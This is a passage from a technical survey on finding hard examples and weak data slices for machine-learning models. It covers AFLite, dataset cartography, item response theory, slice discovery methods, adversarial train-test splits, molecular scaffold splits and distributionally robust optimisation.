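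| Round | Photographs | Score of a typical one | Score of an exception | R(S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 typical, 2 exceptions | 0.92 | 0 | 73% | Removes 2 typical |
| 2 | 6 typical, 2 exceptions | 0.86 | 0 | 64% | Removes 2 typical |
| 3 | 4 typical, 2 exceptions | 0.70 | 0 | 47% | Stops, since no score reaches 0.75 |

The background was a useful cue and is now slightly worse than guessing. The run also shows why AFLite removes only a few examples at a time. All eight typical photographs scored 0.92 in the first round, so removing every example above the threshold at once would have left only the two exceptions. The reverse rule would then have fitted both perfectly.

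In WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues started with about 53,000 questions. They used 6,000 of them to train RoBERTa, a language model, to produce features for the classifiers. They then filtered the remaining 47,000 in rounds. Each round trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and removed up to 500 questions, with a threshold of 0.75. This left 12,282 questions, so the filtering must have taken more than 60 rounds and roughly 4,000 classifiers. AFLite still needed much less computation than an earlier filtering method that retrained a large model in every round, because its classifiers were linear and the features were already computed.

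Many of the removed questions had a pattern of sentiment that gave away the answer. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" either exciting or dull. A model can match the positive word to the thing the monkey loves without working out what happened. A simpler filter, based on associations between single words and answers, missed such patterns. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how differently the features of the two answer options were distributed, using a divergence that is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after the simpler filter, and 0.12 after AFLite.

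To check that AFLite removes shortcuts and leaves the real task intact, Le Bras and colleagues made artificial datasets with a known shortcut. The points of two classes lay in concentric rings, which a straight line can't separate, and 75% of the points had extra features that revealed their class. On the dataset with the most widely separated rings, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, which is about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

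"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" also tests whether AFLite needs all its rounds of filtering. The test uses SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the full dataset and 62.6% on a version that AFLite had cut from 550,000 training pairs to 92,000. When one model filtered SNLI to the same size in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, so its score fell about two thirds as far as it did with AFLite.

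Filtering can also change the mix of labels. The filtered SNLI has many more pairs labelled "neutral" relative to contradictions, so a model that uses it is trained on different label frequencies as well as harder pairs.

### Following one model through training

Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses information that the other methods discard. A network that ends up fitting every training example will have found some of them easy and others difficult along the way. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, one records the probability p_e that the model gives to an example's label. Over E epochs, the example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities,

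μ = (1/E) Σ p_e,

and its variability is their standard deviation,

σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²].

Suppose training lasts five epochs. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 has a confidence of 0.96 and a variability of 0.03, so it is easy to learn. One with 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.23, and is called ambiguous because its probability changes so much between epochs. One with 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 has a confidence of 0.08 and a variability of 0.02, and is hard to learn. Plotting all the examples by confidence and variability gives the map that the method is named after. One can then select the examples in one region of the map, usually the ambiguous or the hard-to-learn ones.

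The method needs labelled training data and one training run. It adds almost no work for someone who was going to train the model anyway. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that it takes a lot of compute for large language models, because someone who only wants to know which examples are hard still has to train one.

### Difficulty estimated from many models

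Kordi and colleagues avoid this cost by using answers that thousands of language models have already given. They estimate difficulty with item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare exam questions and students. In its one-parameter form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i the question's difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore θ_j − β_i. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is 2 higher the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 lower the chance is 12%. The input is a table of right and wrong answers, and a fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain it.

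Researchers estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets using models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. Each dataset had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. The researchers sorted each dataset by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. Qwen3 models, which were not used in the difficulty estimates, scored lower and lower from the easiest bin to the hardest.

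The formula may add little when every model answers every question, because the one-parameter model then ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of how many models got each one wrong. It matters more when different models have answered different questions. The estimates are also easy to get only for public benchmarks, since someone would have to run all the models on a new dataset.

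The examples that are hard for models are often not the ones people would expect. Estimated difficulty rose with the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (rank correlation 0.49), but not on MATH, another set of mathematics problems (−0.08). School grade level was also a poor guide to what is hard for language models.

### Grouping errors into slices

A difficulty score doesn't show what hard examples have in common. For instance, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays often rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Most datasets don't record whether a drain is visible, so they don't identify this group. Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically.

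Later work most often uses *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) for comparison. This three-step method takes the inputs, the correct labels and a model's predictions, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The first step is to embed every input, which means turning it into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space.

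The second step clusters the examples by content and error together. Let z_i be the embedding of example i, y_i its label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. Domino chooses its clusters S_j to maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

The embeddings in each cluster follow a normal distribution, and each cluster has its own frequencies of labels and predictions. With γ = 0, the clusters depend only on the embeddings. A higher γ gives more weight to whether the members of a cluster share a label and a prediction, so errors of the same kind tend to end up together.

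The third step describes each cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, which leaves a vector representing what is unusual about the cluster. It then picks the phrase from a list whose embedding best matches that vector. The clustering takes little work when a model like CLIP is available for the kind of data being studied, but Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train their own model for brain-wave recordings.

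Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches for one high-loss region at a time. It gives example i the weight w_i = max(1 − c‖x_i − μ‖², 0), where x_i is the example's position in the model's last layer, and adjusts the centre μ and the tightness c to maximise the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least, for example, 2% of the number of examples in the dataset, since otherwise the best region would contain only the single example with the highest loss. Finding a region took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

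More recent methods try to connect the slices to concepts that people understand. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses a model that first predicts named concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then predicts the label from them. It clusters only the model's errors, by the concepts most responsible for them. On Waterbirds, one slice consisted of landbirds that the model had mistaken for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds described as medium size in the data are waterbirds. The model correctly classified around 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone did not explain these errors. The drawback is that someone has to supply the concepts, and on Waterbirds there were 112 just for parts of the bird.

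*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from descriptions instead of clusters. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and a vision-language model scores how well each object in the images fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if the error rate rises with this score. It kept dumpsters that look like trucks as a condition and rejected very distant cars, for which the errors showed no consistent trend.

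LADDER, another method from 2025, also starts from language. According to *CASPER* (2026), it retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind a model's errors, and the images that lack those attributes become candidate slices. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. It embeds questions by both their topic and how the tested model fails on them, and discards failures outside dense clusters. A language model then describes each cluster with the help of similar questions that the tested model got right.

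### How often discovered slices match planted ones

To test these methods, researchers need models whose weak slices they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In each case, a model did badly on a known slice because the slice was rare in training, because a cue was correlated with the label, or because many of its labels were wrong. Their own method, Domino, found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. For photographs, the first phrase Domino suggested was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

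In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of simple shapes and mislabelled chosen combinations in the training data so that they would know every weakness of the models they tested, which is impossible with ordinary photographs. They also introduced PlaneSpot, which reduces a model's representation of the images to two dimensions before clustering. All the blindspot discovery methods they tested did worse when a model had more than one weak slice, often because they merged several slices into one. The methods also did much worse on real photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues required only 50% overlap there, compared with 80% for the shapes.

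Most newer studies report precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. Domino appears in all these comparisons, and its results vary widely.

| Test | Measure | Domino | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,235 planted slices (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | Share of slices found | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Simple shapes (Plumb and colleagues) | Share of slices found | 0.64 | 0.88 (PlaneSpot) |
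| Real photographs (Plumb and colleagues) | Share of slices found | 0.38 | 0.48 (PlaneSpot) |
| Waterbirds (Konforti and colleagues) | Precision at 10 | 0.62 | 0.83 (CB-SLICE) |
| Waterbirds (Zhang and colleagues) | Precision at 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 (several) |
| Objects in unusual contexts (Zhang and colleagues) | Precision at 10 | 0.27 | 0.69 (GH-ESD) |

The two Waterbirds results differ even though the method is the same. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where waterbirds on land are much rarer, and so harder to find, than in the official validation set. Someone looking for an unknown weakness usually has data closer to theirs, where the hard examples are rare.

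Precision at 10 can also make a slice look purer than it is. In the test by Konforti and colleagues, 62% of the ten most typical members of Domino's slices belonged to the planted slices, but only 24% of all members did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 83% and 76%. The difference may not matter to a developer who looks at ten pictures to diagnose a problem, but one who trains on a whole Domino slice would be training mostly on images from outside the planted slice.

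Planted slices are also simpler than many real errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three experts define 21 slices from the errors that real object detectors made, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of similar slices for a second task. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags each object with attributes and searches for combinations with many errors. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, 74% of them relevant to an expert's slice, while HiBug2 returned 3,666, of which 36% were relevant. But before the test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs outside the experts' slices with correct answers, which removed the other errors that a method has to handle in ordinary use.

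### Dependence on the filter model

If hard examples are hard for only one model, a dataset made from them will soon be out of date. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with features from three different models. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the version filtered with an older model based on word vectors, 71.4% on the version filtered with BERT, its predecessor, and 62.6% on the version filtered with RoBERTa itself. ESIM with ELMo features, an older model, scored 61.5%, 54.2% and 51.9% on the same three versions. Much of the difficulty is therefore shared between models, but switching the filter from BERT to RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points and ESIM's by only 2.3, which suggests that some of it is specific to the filter model. The filtered versions also differ in size, from 138,000 training pairs to 92,000, which may account for some of the differences in score.

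Dataset cartography and selection by one model's errors both depend on a single model. Item response theory depends much less on any one model because it combines results from thousands of them. It could still miss weaknesses of a new model that differs from all of these, or include examples that are hard only for older models.

Slice discovery looks for the weaknesses of a particular model, so its results should depend on that model, but they also depend on the embedding. For models they had trained, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings of photographs gave a precision at 10 nearly 15 points higher than the model's own representation did. The advantage was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading cue, probably because its own representation then contains that cue. Plumb and colleagues found that methods using the tested model's own representation were less sensitive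 to the kind of feature that defined a slice.

### Mislabelled examples

AFLite removes examples that its classifiers predict correctly, so it tends to keep mislabelled ones. Suppose the "camel on grass" in the example with ten photographs is really a cow mislabelled as a camel. Its background and label are the same as before, so it still scores 0 and stays in the dataset. As AFLite removes easy examples, errors like this become a larger share of what is left.

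Evidence from real data suggests the same but is not conclusive. Le Bras and colleagues estimate that human accuracy is 88.1% on the full SNLI and 77.8% on the version filtered with RoBERTa. Wrong or debatable labels would lower human accuracy, but so would difficult sentences. In one of their artificial datasets, they flipped some labels, and AFLite removed most of the mislabelled points. However, they flipped labels only on points with the extra features. If those features agreed with the wrong labels, the points were easy to predict, which would explain their removal, whereas ordinary labelling mistakes have no such cue.

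In dataset cartography, mislabelled examples tend to have low confidence and low variability, because similar examples with correct labels teach the model the right answer. Selecting ambiguous examples rather than hard-to-learn ones therefore avoids many of them. In item response theory, a question with a wrong answer key gets a very high difficulty, because good models are reliably marked wrong on it. The one-parameter version can't identify such questions, but adding a second parameter, for how strongly the chance of success rises with ability, can help.

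Requiring the examples in a slice to be similar removes isolated mistakes. On the Amazon reviews, Spotlight's first region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained classifier consistently called negative. Another region contained long-winded reviews of novels. But similar examples can also share a labelling error. In some of the tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, the planted slice was hard because many of its labels were wrong, and Domino correctly found it. Such a slice is useful to someone who will correct the labels, but training on it before they are corrected is harmful.

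### Whether a person can say what a slice contains

AFLite, cartography and item response theory score examples but don't describe what the hard ones have in common, so people have to read the selected examples and look for a pattern, as Sakaguchi and colleagues did with the sentiment words. Slice discovery is meant to make this easier. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of the model's errors.

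Johnson and colleagues then collected new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. Of the descriptions they could test, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

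A description that fitted more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would produce a group made up entirely of zebras with people, all of them errors, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model never recognises such zebras. Avoiding this mistake requires checking the description against all the examples that fit it, including those the model got right. GH-ESD does this automatically by testing whether errors become more common as objects fit a condition better.

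## Experiments with adversarial train–test splits

Researchers can also make a hard test by using an adversarial split, which divides an existing dataset so that the test set is unlike the training set. All the examples were collected and labelled in the same round, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to a new camera, a new website or different instructions to the annotators.

### Ways to divide a dataset

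Most methods start from embeddings. A cluster split groups the embeddings and assigns each cluster entirely to training or test, so near-duplicates usually stay together. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) describes two ways to choose the test clusters. The first selects any set of clusters that matches the target test size and label proportions. The second, the closest split, starts with the cluster farthest from the rest and adds its nearest neighbours, so the test set covers a single region of the embedding space.

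A distance split tests on the examples farthest from the average embedding. An example near the average can still have few close neighbours, so density splits test on isolated examples instead. A graph-cut split links similar examples, weights each link by similarity, and divides the examples into two parts so that the links between them have the lowest total weight.

Other methods measure how different the two parts are as a whole and search for the division that makes this difference largest. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For training examples x₁, …, xₙ, test examples z₁, …, zₘ and a function φ that turns an example into a list of features, it is defined by

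MMD² = ‖(1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(zⱼ)‖²,

the squared distance between the average features of the two parts. Suppose the examples are the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 4, and φ(x) = x. Training on 0 and 1 and testing on 3 and 4 gives averages of 0.5 and 3.5, so MMD² is 9. Training on 0 and 4 and testing on 1 and 3 gives an MMD² of 0, although the training numbers are more spread out. In practice φ contains many more features, so that the measure also reflects differences in spread and shape. *Nonlinear Embedding Transform for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses a weighted form of the same formula for the opposite purpose, to find the training examples that most resemble a target dataset and validate on those.

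The Wasserstein distance between two parts of a dataset is the smallest average distance that the points of one part must move to coincide with the points of the other. For example, moving 0 and 1 onto 3 and 4 gives a distance of 3. Finding the split with the largest Wasserstein distance would take too long on a real dataset, so Søgaard and colleagues approximated it by picking an example at random and testing on its nearest neighbours.

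*Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) tests models on the texts to which GPT-2, an early large language model, assigns the lowest log-probability. Godbole and Jia fine-tuned GPT-2 on two thirds of the data at a time and used it to score the remaining third, so that it never scored a text it had been fine-tuned on. Long texts get low probabilities because they contain more words, so a second version of the split picks the least likely texts among those of similar length.

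*Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) introduced bias-amplified splits, which also use the labels. Suppose that one cluster contains 90 photographs of cows and 10 of camels, all on grass, and another contains 90 of camels and 10 of cows, all on sand. The training set consists of the 180 photographs with their cluster's majority label, and the test set consists of the other 20. A model that predicts the label from the background alone would be right on every training photograph and wrong on every test photograph.

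### The Splytters experiments

Larson and Shah implemented 31 splitting methods in one library, so researchers can compare them on the same data. In their main experiments, they embedded texts with a fixed language encoder, trained a linear classifier on 70% of them and tested it on the rest, with ten random seeds. They applied the methods that ignore labels to each class separately, so the label frequencies stayed the same. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes.

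The table shows how many accuracy points the classifier lost compared with a random split. "Minority labels" is a version of the bias-amplified split that adds similar examples to bring the test set up to the usual size.

| Split | Question types (TREC) | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | User requests (CLINC-150) | Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a random split | 87.2% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
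| Distance | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Graph cut | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Density | 20.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Maximum MMD | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Minority labels | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |

The largest drop was 36.1 points, from 87.2% to about 51% accuracy for one classifier. Two control splits changed accuracy by no more than 0.5 points. One was random but kept the label frequencies equal, and the other divided every cluster proportionally between training and test. Splitting class by class therefore does not reduce accuracy much by itself, and neither does clustering, as long as the training and test sets both contain examples from every cluster.

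The size of the performance drop depends heavily on the splitting method and its settings. Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters in the minority-label split from 5 to 200, which changed the drop by a median of 15.9 points across twelve text, image and audio datasets. With so many methods and settings available, researchers can easily find a split on which a given model scores poorly.

Label balance also affects the results. When a model had to label each patch of a photograph, splitting the data by whole clusters lowered its score from 75.5 to about 23. But 70% of the object patches in the test set belonged to classes nearly absent from the training set, so much of this drop was due to label shift.

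Larson and Shah also fine-tuned two larger models, ResNet-50 and LayoutLMv3, on 400,000 scanned documents of 16 types, which they split by how the pages looked. ResNet-50 uses only the image of the page, while LayoutLMv3 also uses its text and layout.

| Split | ResNet-50 | LayoutLMv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a random split | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| Drop on a distance split | 19.9 points | 11.9 points |
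| Drop on a cluster split | 24.3 points | 14.9 points |

LayoutLMv3 lost fewer points than ResNet-50, perhaps because a page that looks unfamiliar can still contain familiar text. But it also started with fewer errors. On the cluster split, its error rate rose by a factor of 3.9, from 5.1% to 20.0%, compared with a factor of 3.6 for ResNet-50. Which model is more robust therefore depends on whether we compare the absolute or the relative increase in errors.

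### Different does not mean difficult

As mentioned earlier, the graph-cut split of SST-2 did not reduce the sentiment classifier's accuracy, even though the two parts differed in length. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3. A second classifier, trained to tell the two parts apart, had an AUC of 0.995. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random test sentence above a random training sentence, so chance is 0.5. A distance split of the same sentences lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by 29.1 points.

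The split that explicitly maximises MMD was among the easiest in the table, perhaps partly because the search for the maximum is only approximate. But MMD measures distance without accounting for which differences matter for the task, so even an exact search could separate the examples by a property that the classifier can handle.

Measures like MMD are also symmetric, so they give the same value whether a model moves from common examples to rare ones or the other way round. Godbole and Jia tested both directions. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that Le Bras and colleagues filtered with AFLite, the language model ELECTRA scored 91.0% on random splits, 82.6% when trained on likely sentences and tested on unlikely ones, and 96.7% in the reverse direction.

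Compared with random splits, the likelihood splits caused 93% more errors on SNLI, 59% more on turning questions into database queries, and 33% more on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy, however, fell by more percentage points on database queries (12.6) than on SNLI (8.4). Long questions explained part of the drop on database queries. When Godbole and Jia compared only texts of similar length, accuracy on this task rose from 66.0% to 71.3%, still below the 78.6% on random splits.

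Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.7% to 83.6%, so some of the unlikely sentences are probably difficult or ambiguous for anyone, and better training probably could not recover all of the 8.4 points. The likelihood split did not particularly disadvantage GPT-2, which was used to choose the test examples. On the database task, GPT-2 trailed a stronger model by 9.3 points on random splits and 8.8 points on the likelihood split.

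The most extreme drops come from splits based on what a model has learned about the task. Züfle and colleagues fine-tuned four language models to detect hate speech, clustered the models' internal representations of the posts, and used the clusters to split the data. On posts from Reddit, the models had F1 scores of about 82% on random splits. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. On the closest split, most scores were between 0 and 25%. On a second dataset, with three labels, the scores fell by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

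Models trained on the training part did about as well on a separate random sample as models trained on random splits, so the training part was good enough to learn from. A split made with one model was also hard for the other three, though slightly less so. Embeddings from models that had not been fine-tuned for hate speech produced easier splits.

It is not clear what the hard posts have in common. On the second dataset, the drop was smaller when the training and test sets shared more words (a correlation of −0.51), but on Reddit there was no such relation. When Züfle and colleagues plotted one of the splits, the test posts lay in a mixed area between the ordinary and the hateful posts. That test set may therefore contain a high share of borderline posts as well as unfamiliar ones. Züfle and colleagues say their splits are likely to underestimate performance in actual use and advise against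 using them to represent it.

### Do adversarial splits predict performance on new data?

An adversarial split can be difficult without accurately predicting how a model will perform on new data. Søgaard and colleagues used seven tasks to test how well such splits predict this performance. For part-of-speech tagging, for example, they trained a model on the Wall Street Journal and tested it on news from the Xinhua agency. For emoji prediction, the new data were tweets from a later day.

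They measured the share of a simple baseline's errors that a model avoids. If the baseline is random guessing that is right 50% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time avoids 80% of the baseline's errors.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial (Wasserstein) split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
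| Whether two words have swapped places | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News topics | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (average error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The mean squared difference from performance on the new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by sentence length and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The task with swapped words accounts for more than half of the figure for random splits, but the ranking is the same without it. Even the adversarial splits greatly overestimated performance on swapped words. They also underestimated performance on emojis, where the model did worse than random guessing on the split but better on the new tweets.

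Random splits could also favour the wrong model. Removing the final layer of the part-of-speech model lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on the Xinhua text from 0.927 to 0.930.

The Xinhua text looked similar to the Wall Street Journal text. A simple classifier based on common words could tell the Journal's validation data from its test data with 64% accuracy, and from the Xinhua text with 69%. This small change still lowered the score, although the nearly perfect separation on SST-2 did not lower the score there.

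*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, which favours random splits, took its new samples from the original datasets by setting aside part of each, either at random or by maximising the Wasserstein distance. It then split the remainder in the same two ways. A random sample from a dataset will resemble a random test set from the same source, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Søgaard and colleagues, whose new samples came from other publications or later dates.

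Some changes are hard to anticipate from the old data. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline model on articles from 1994 to 1998 and another on a similar number from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on articles from 2004. The model trained on older articles scored 0.161 and the one trained on newer articles scored 0.208. Copying the first sentence of the article scores 0.110. One reason for the gap between the models was that newspapers had increasingly dropped the full stops from "U.S.". A split by meaning would probably leave both spellings in both the training and test sets. When the dates are known, splitting by date tests for this kind of change directly. Dhar and colleagues list splitting by date among the safeguards against a mismatch between a test and the intended use.

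### Scaffold and cluster splits in chemistry

Drug researchers want models that can predict the properties of untested molecules. Random splits are too easy for this purpose, because chemists often test many variants of the same molecule. The usual alternative, a scaffold split, reduces each molecule to its scaffold (its rings and the links between them) and keeps all molecules with the same scaffold in the same part of the split.

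But two scaffolds can differ by a single atom, or one can contain the other. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, compared four ways of splitting the same 33,118 molecules by training 8,400 models on results from 60 cancer cell lines. Scaffold splits were only slightly harder than random ones. Butina clustering, a standard way of grouping similar molecules, gave harder splits. The hardest splits came from using UMAP to compress the description of each molecule into a few numbers before clustering.

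Some datasets can hardly be grouped by scaffold. *KinDEL* (2024), a dataset of possible drugs that block enzymes called kinases, has about 300,000 scaffolds. Many belong to only one molecule, and the most common is a plain benzene ring. *KinDEL* uses UMAP clusters instead.

The effect of a scaffold split also depends on the property being predicted. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), the scaffold split raised the error by 38% on ESOL, a set of solubility measurements, and by 83% on FreeSolv, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve from a gas into water. It raised the error by only 4% for lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat. Lipophilicity depends largely on small groups of atoms, which can appear in many scaffolds.

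The choice of split can change which model looks best. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models on eight datasets in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*. In-distribution and out-of-distribution performance correlated at about 0.9 under scaffold splits, but only about 0.4 under cluster splits. A developer who expects molecules like those in a held-out cluster can't rely on the in-distribution score to choose a model.

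To separate the effect of unfamiliar molecules from the effects of test size and grouping, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, compared two splits with the same groups of molecules and the same proportions of training, validation and test data. One assigned groups by an ordinary scaffold procedure. The other ranked each group s by

q(s) = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d),

where r is the group's distance from the centre of the data and d its average distance from the ten nearest groups, and tested on the groups with the highest q. Over six tasks, the second split raised the error by a median of 87%.

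The mean increase was 130%, mostly because of one task, predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. A small neural network's AUC on this task fell from 0.879 to 0.409, which is worse than chance. As the test molecules became more remote, the share that could enter the brain fell from 65% to 14%, while the network's average estimate rose from 0.71 to 0.91. A larger network that represents molecules as graphs scored 0.659 on the same split, so the worse-than-chance result depended on the model as well as the data.

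Harder splits are not necessarily more realistic. Guo and colleagues call a split realistic if its test molecules differ from the training molecules about as much as those in today's large chemical libraries do. This definition is sensible for a company that plans to search one of those libraries. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports Sheridan's finding that very dissimilar splits gave estimates that were too pessimistic and that splits by date came closest to performance on later molecules. Most public datasets don't record the dates. The survey also reports two objections to UMAP splits: the compression loses some of the similarity between molecules, and clusters of very unequal size can make the scores unstable.

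Adversarial splits can show how sensitive a model is to a particular shift. To choose a shift that resembles future use, researchers need other evidence, such as dates or the contents of the library a company plans to search.

### Putting the hard examples back

As with the hard MRI scans, a model may lose accuracy on an adversarial split because the test examples are harder for any model or because it has not trained on similar ones. The split keeps similar examples out of the training data, so the results can't distinguish between these two causes.

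Reif and Schwartz separated these causes by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on two training sets of equal size. One was a random subset of the original training data, and the other contained only examples with the majority label of their cluster. They tested both resulting models on the same minority examples. The task in MultiNLI, as in SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in QQP is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

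| Training data | Test data | MultiNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Ordinary examples | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Random subset | Minority examples | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Majority examples only | Minority examples | 50.5% | 31.3% |

On MultiNLI, accuracy was 18.4 points lower on minority examples even when the training data included some. Removing them from training lowered accuracy by another 21.4 points. On QQP, the two drops were 19.8 and 40.5 points. But accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by only two or three points, so a random test would hardly have revealed the loss.

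Accuracy also fell on HANS, a test set that other researchers had designed by hand. Its sentence pairs have many words in common, and in half of its categories the second sentence does not follow from the first. On those pairs, a model trained on the random subset was right 55.7% of the time, while one trained only on majority examples was right 2.9% of the time. The first model had evidently learned something from the minority examples in ordinary data that carried over to a separately built test. However, both tests penalise a model for relying on superficial patterns in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about how models handle a change of topic or period.

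Reif and Schwartz then put minority examples back into the training data. Restoring 20% of them closed about half of the gap to training on the full data. Further gains came slowly, and the model still performed worse than one trained on the full data even with 70% restored. This suggests that a few hard examples can be valuable when the training data contain none, but it doesn't show that adding more than the original data contained would help.

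Changing how a model trains helped much less. Reif and Schwartz kept only the majority examples for training and tried two known remedies. Giving less weight to examples that a shortcut could solve raised accuracy on MultiNLI's minority examples from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training on the most ambiguous third raised it to 51.4%. Training on the full data gave 71.9%. Zheng and colleagues penalized high losses on unusual groups of training molecules, and the error on their hard test set fell by only 0.16% on average, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The penalty could protect against new mixtures of the groups in the training data, but the test molecules lay outside those groups.

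## What theory predicts about training on worst-case slices

Zheng and colleagues' penalty on high losses in unusual groups of molecules follows the same idea as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO minimises the loss on the worst distribution in a stated set, rather than the average loss. The choice of set largely determines which shifts DRO can protect against, and even whether it produces a different model than minimising the average loss would.

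### A game between a learner and an adversary

DRO looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where ℓ is the loss on an example with input x and label y, E_Q is the average over data that follow the distribution Q, and U is the set of distributions to prepare for. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game. An adversary gives more weight to the training examples with high losses, and the learner then adjusts θ to reduce the weighted loss. The adversary is only a step in the training program, which recalculates the weights as the losses change.

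If U contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ordinary training. A common choice for U is a ball, which contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that a ball limits the size of a shift but does not account for how shifts arise. A ball large enough to include the realistic shifts may therefore include many that could never happen, and training has to protect against those too.

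### The worst slice of a given size

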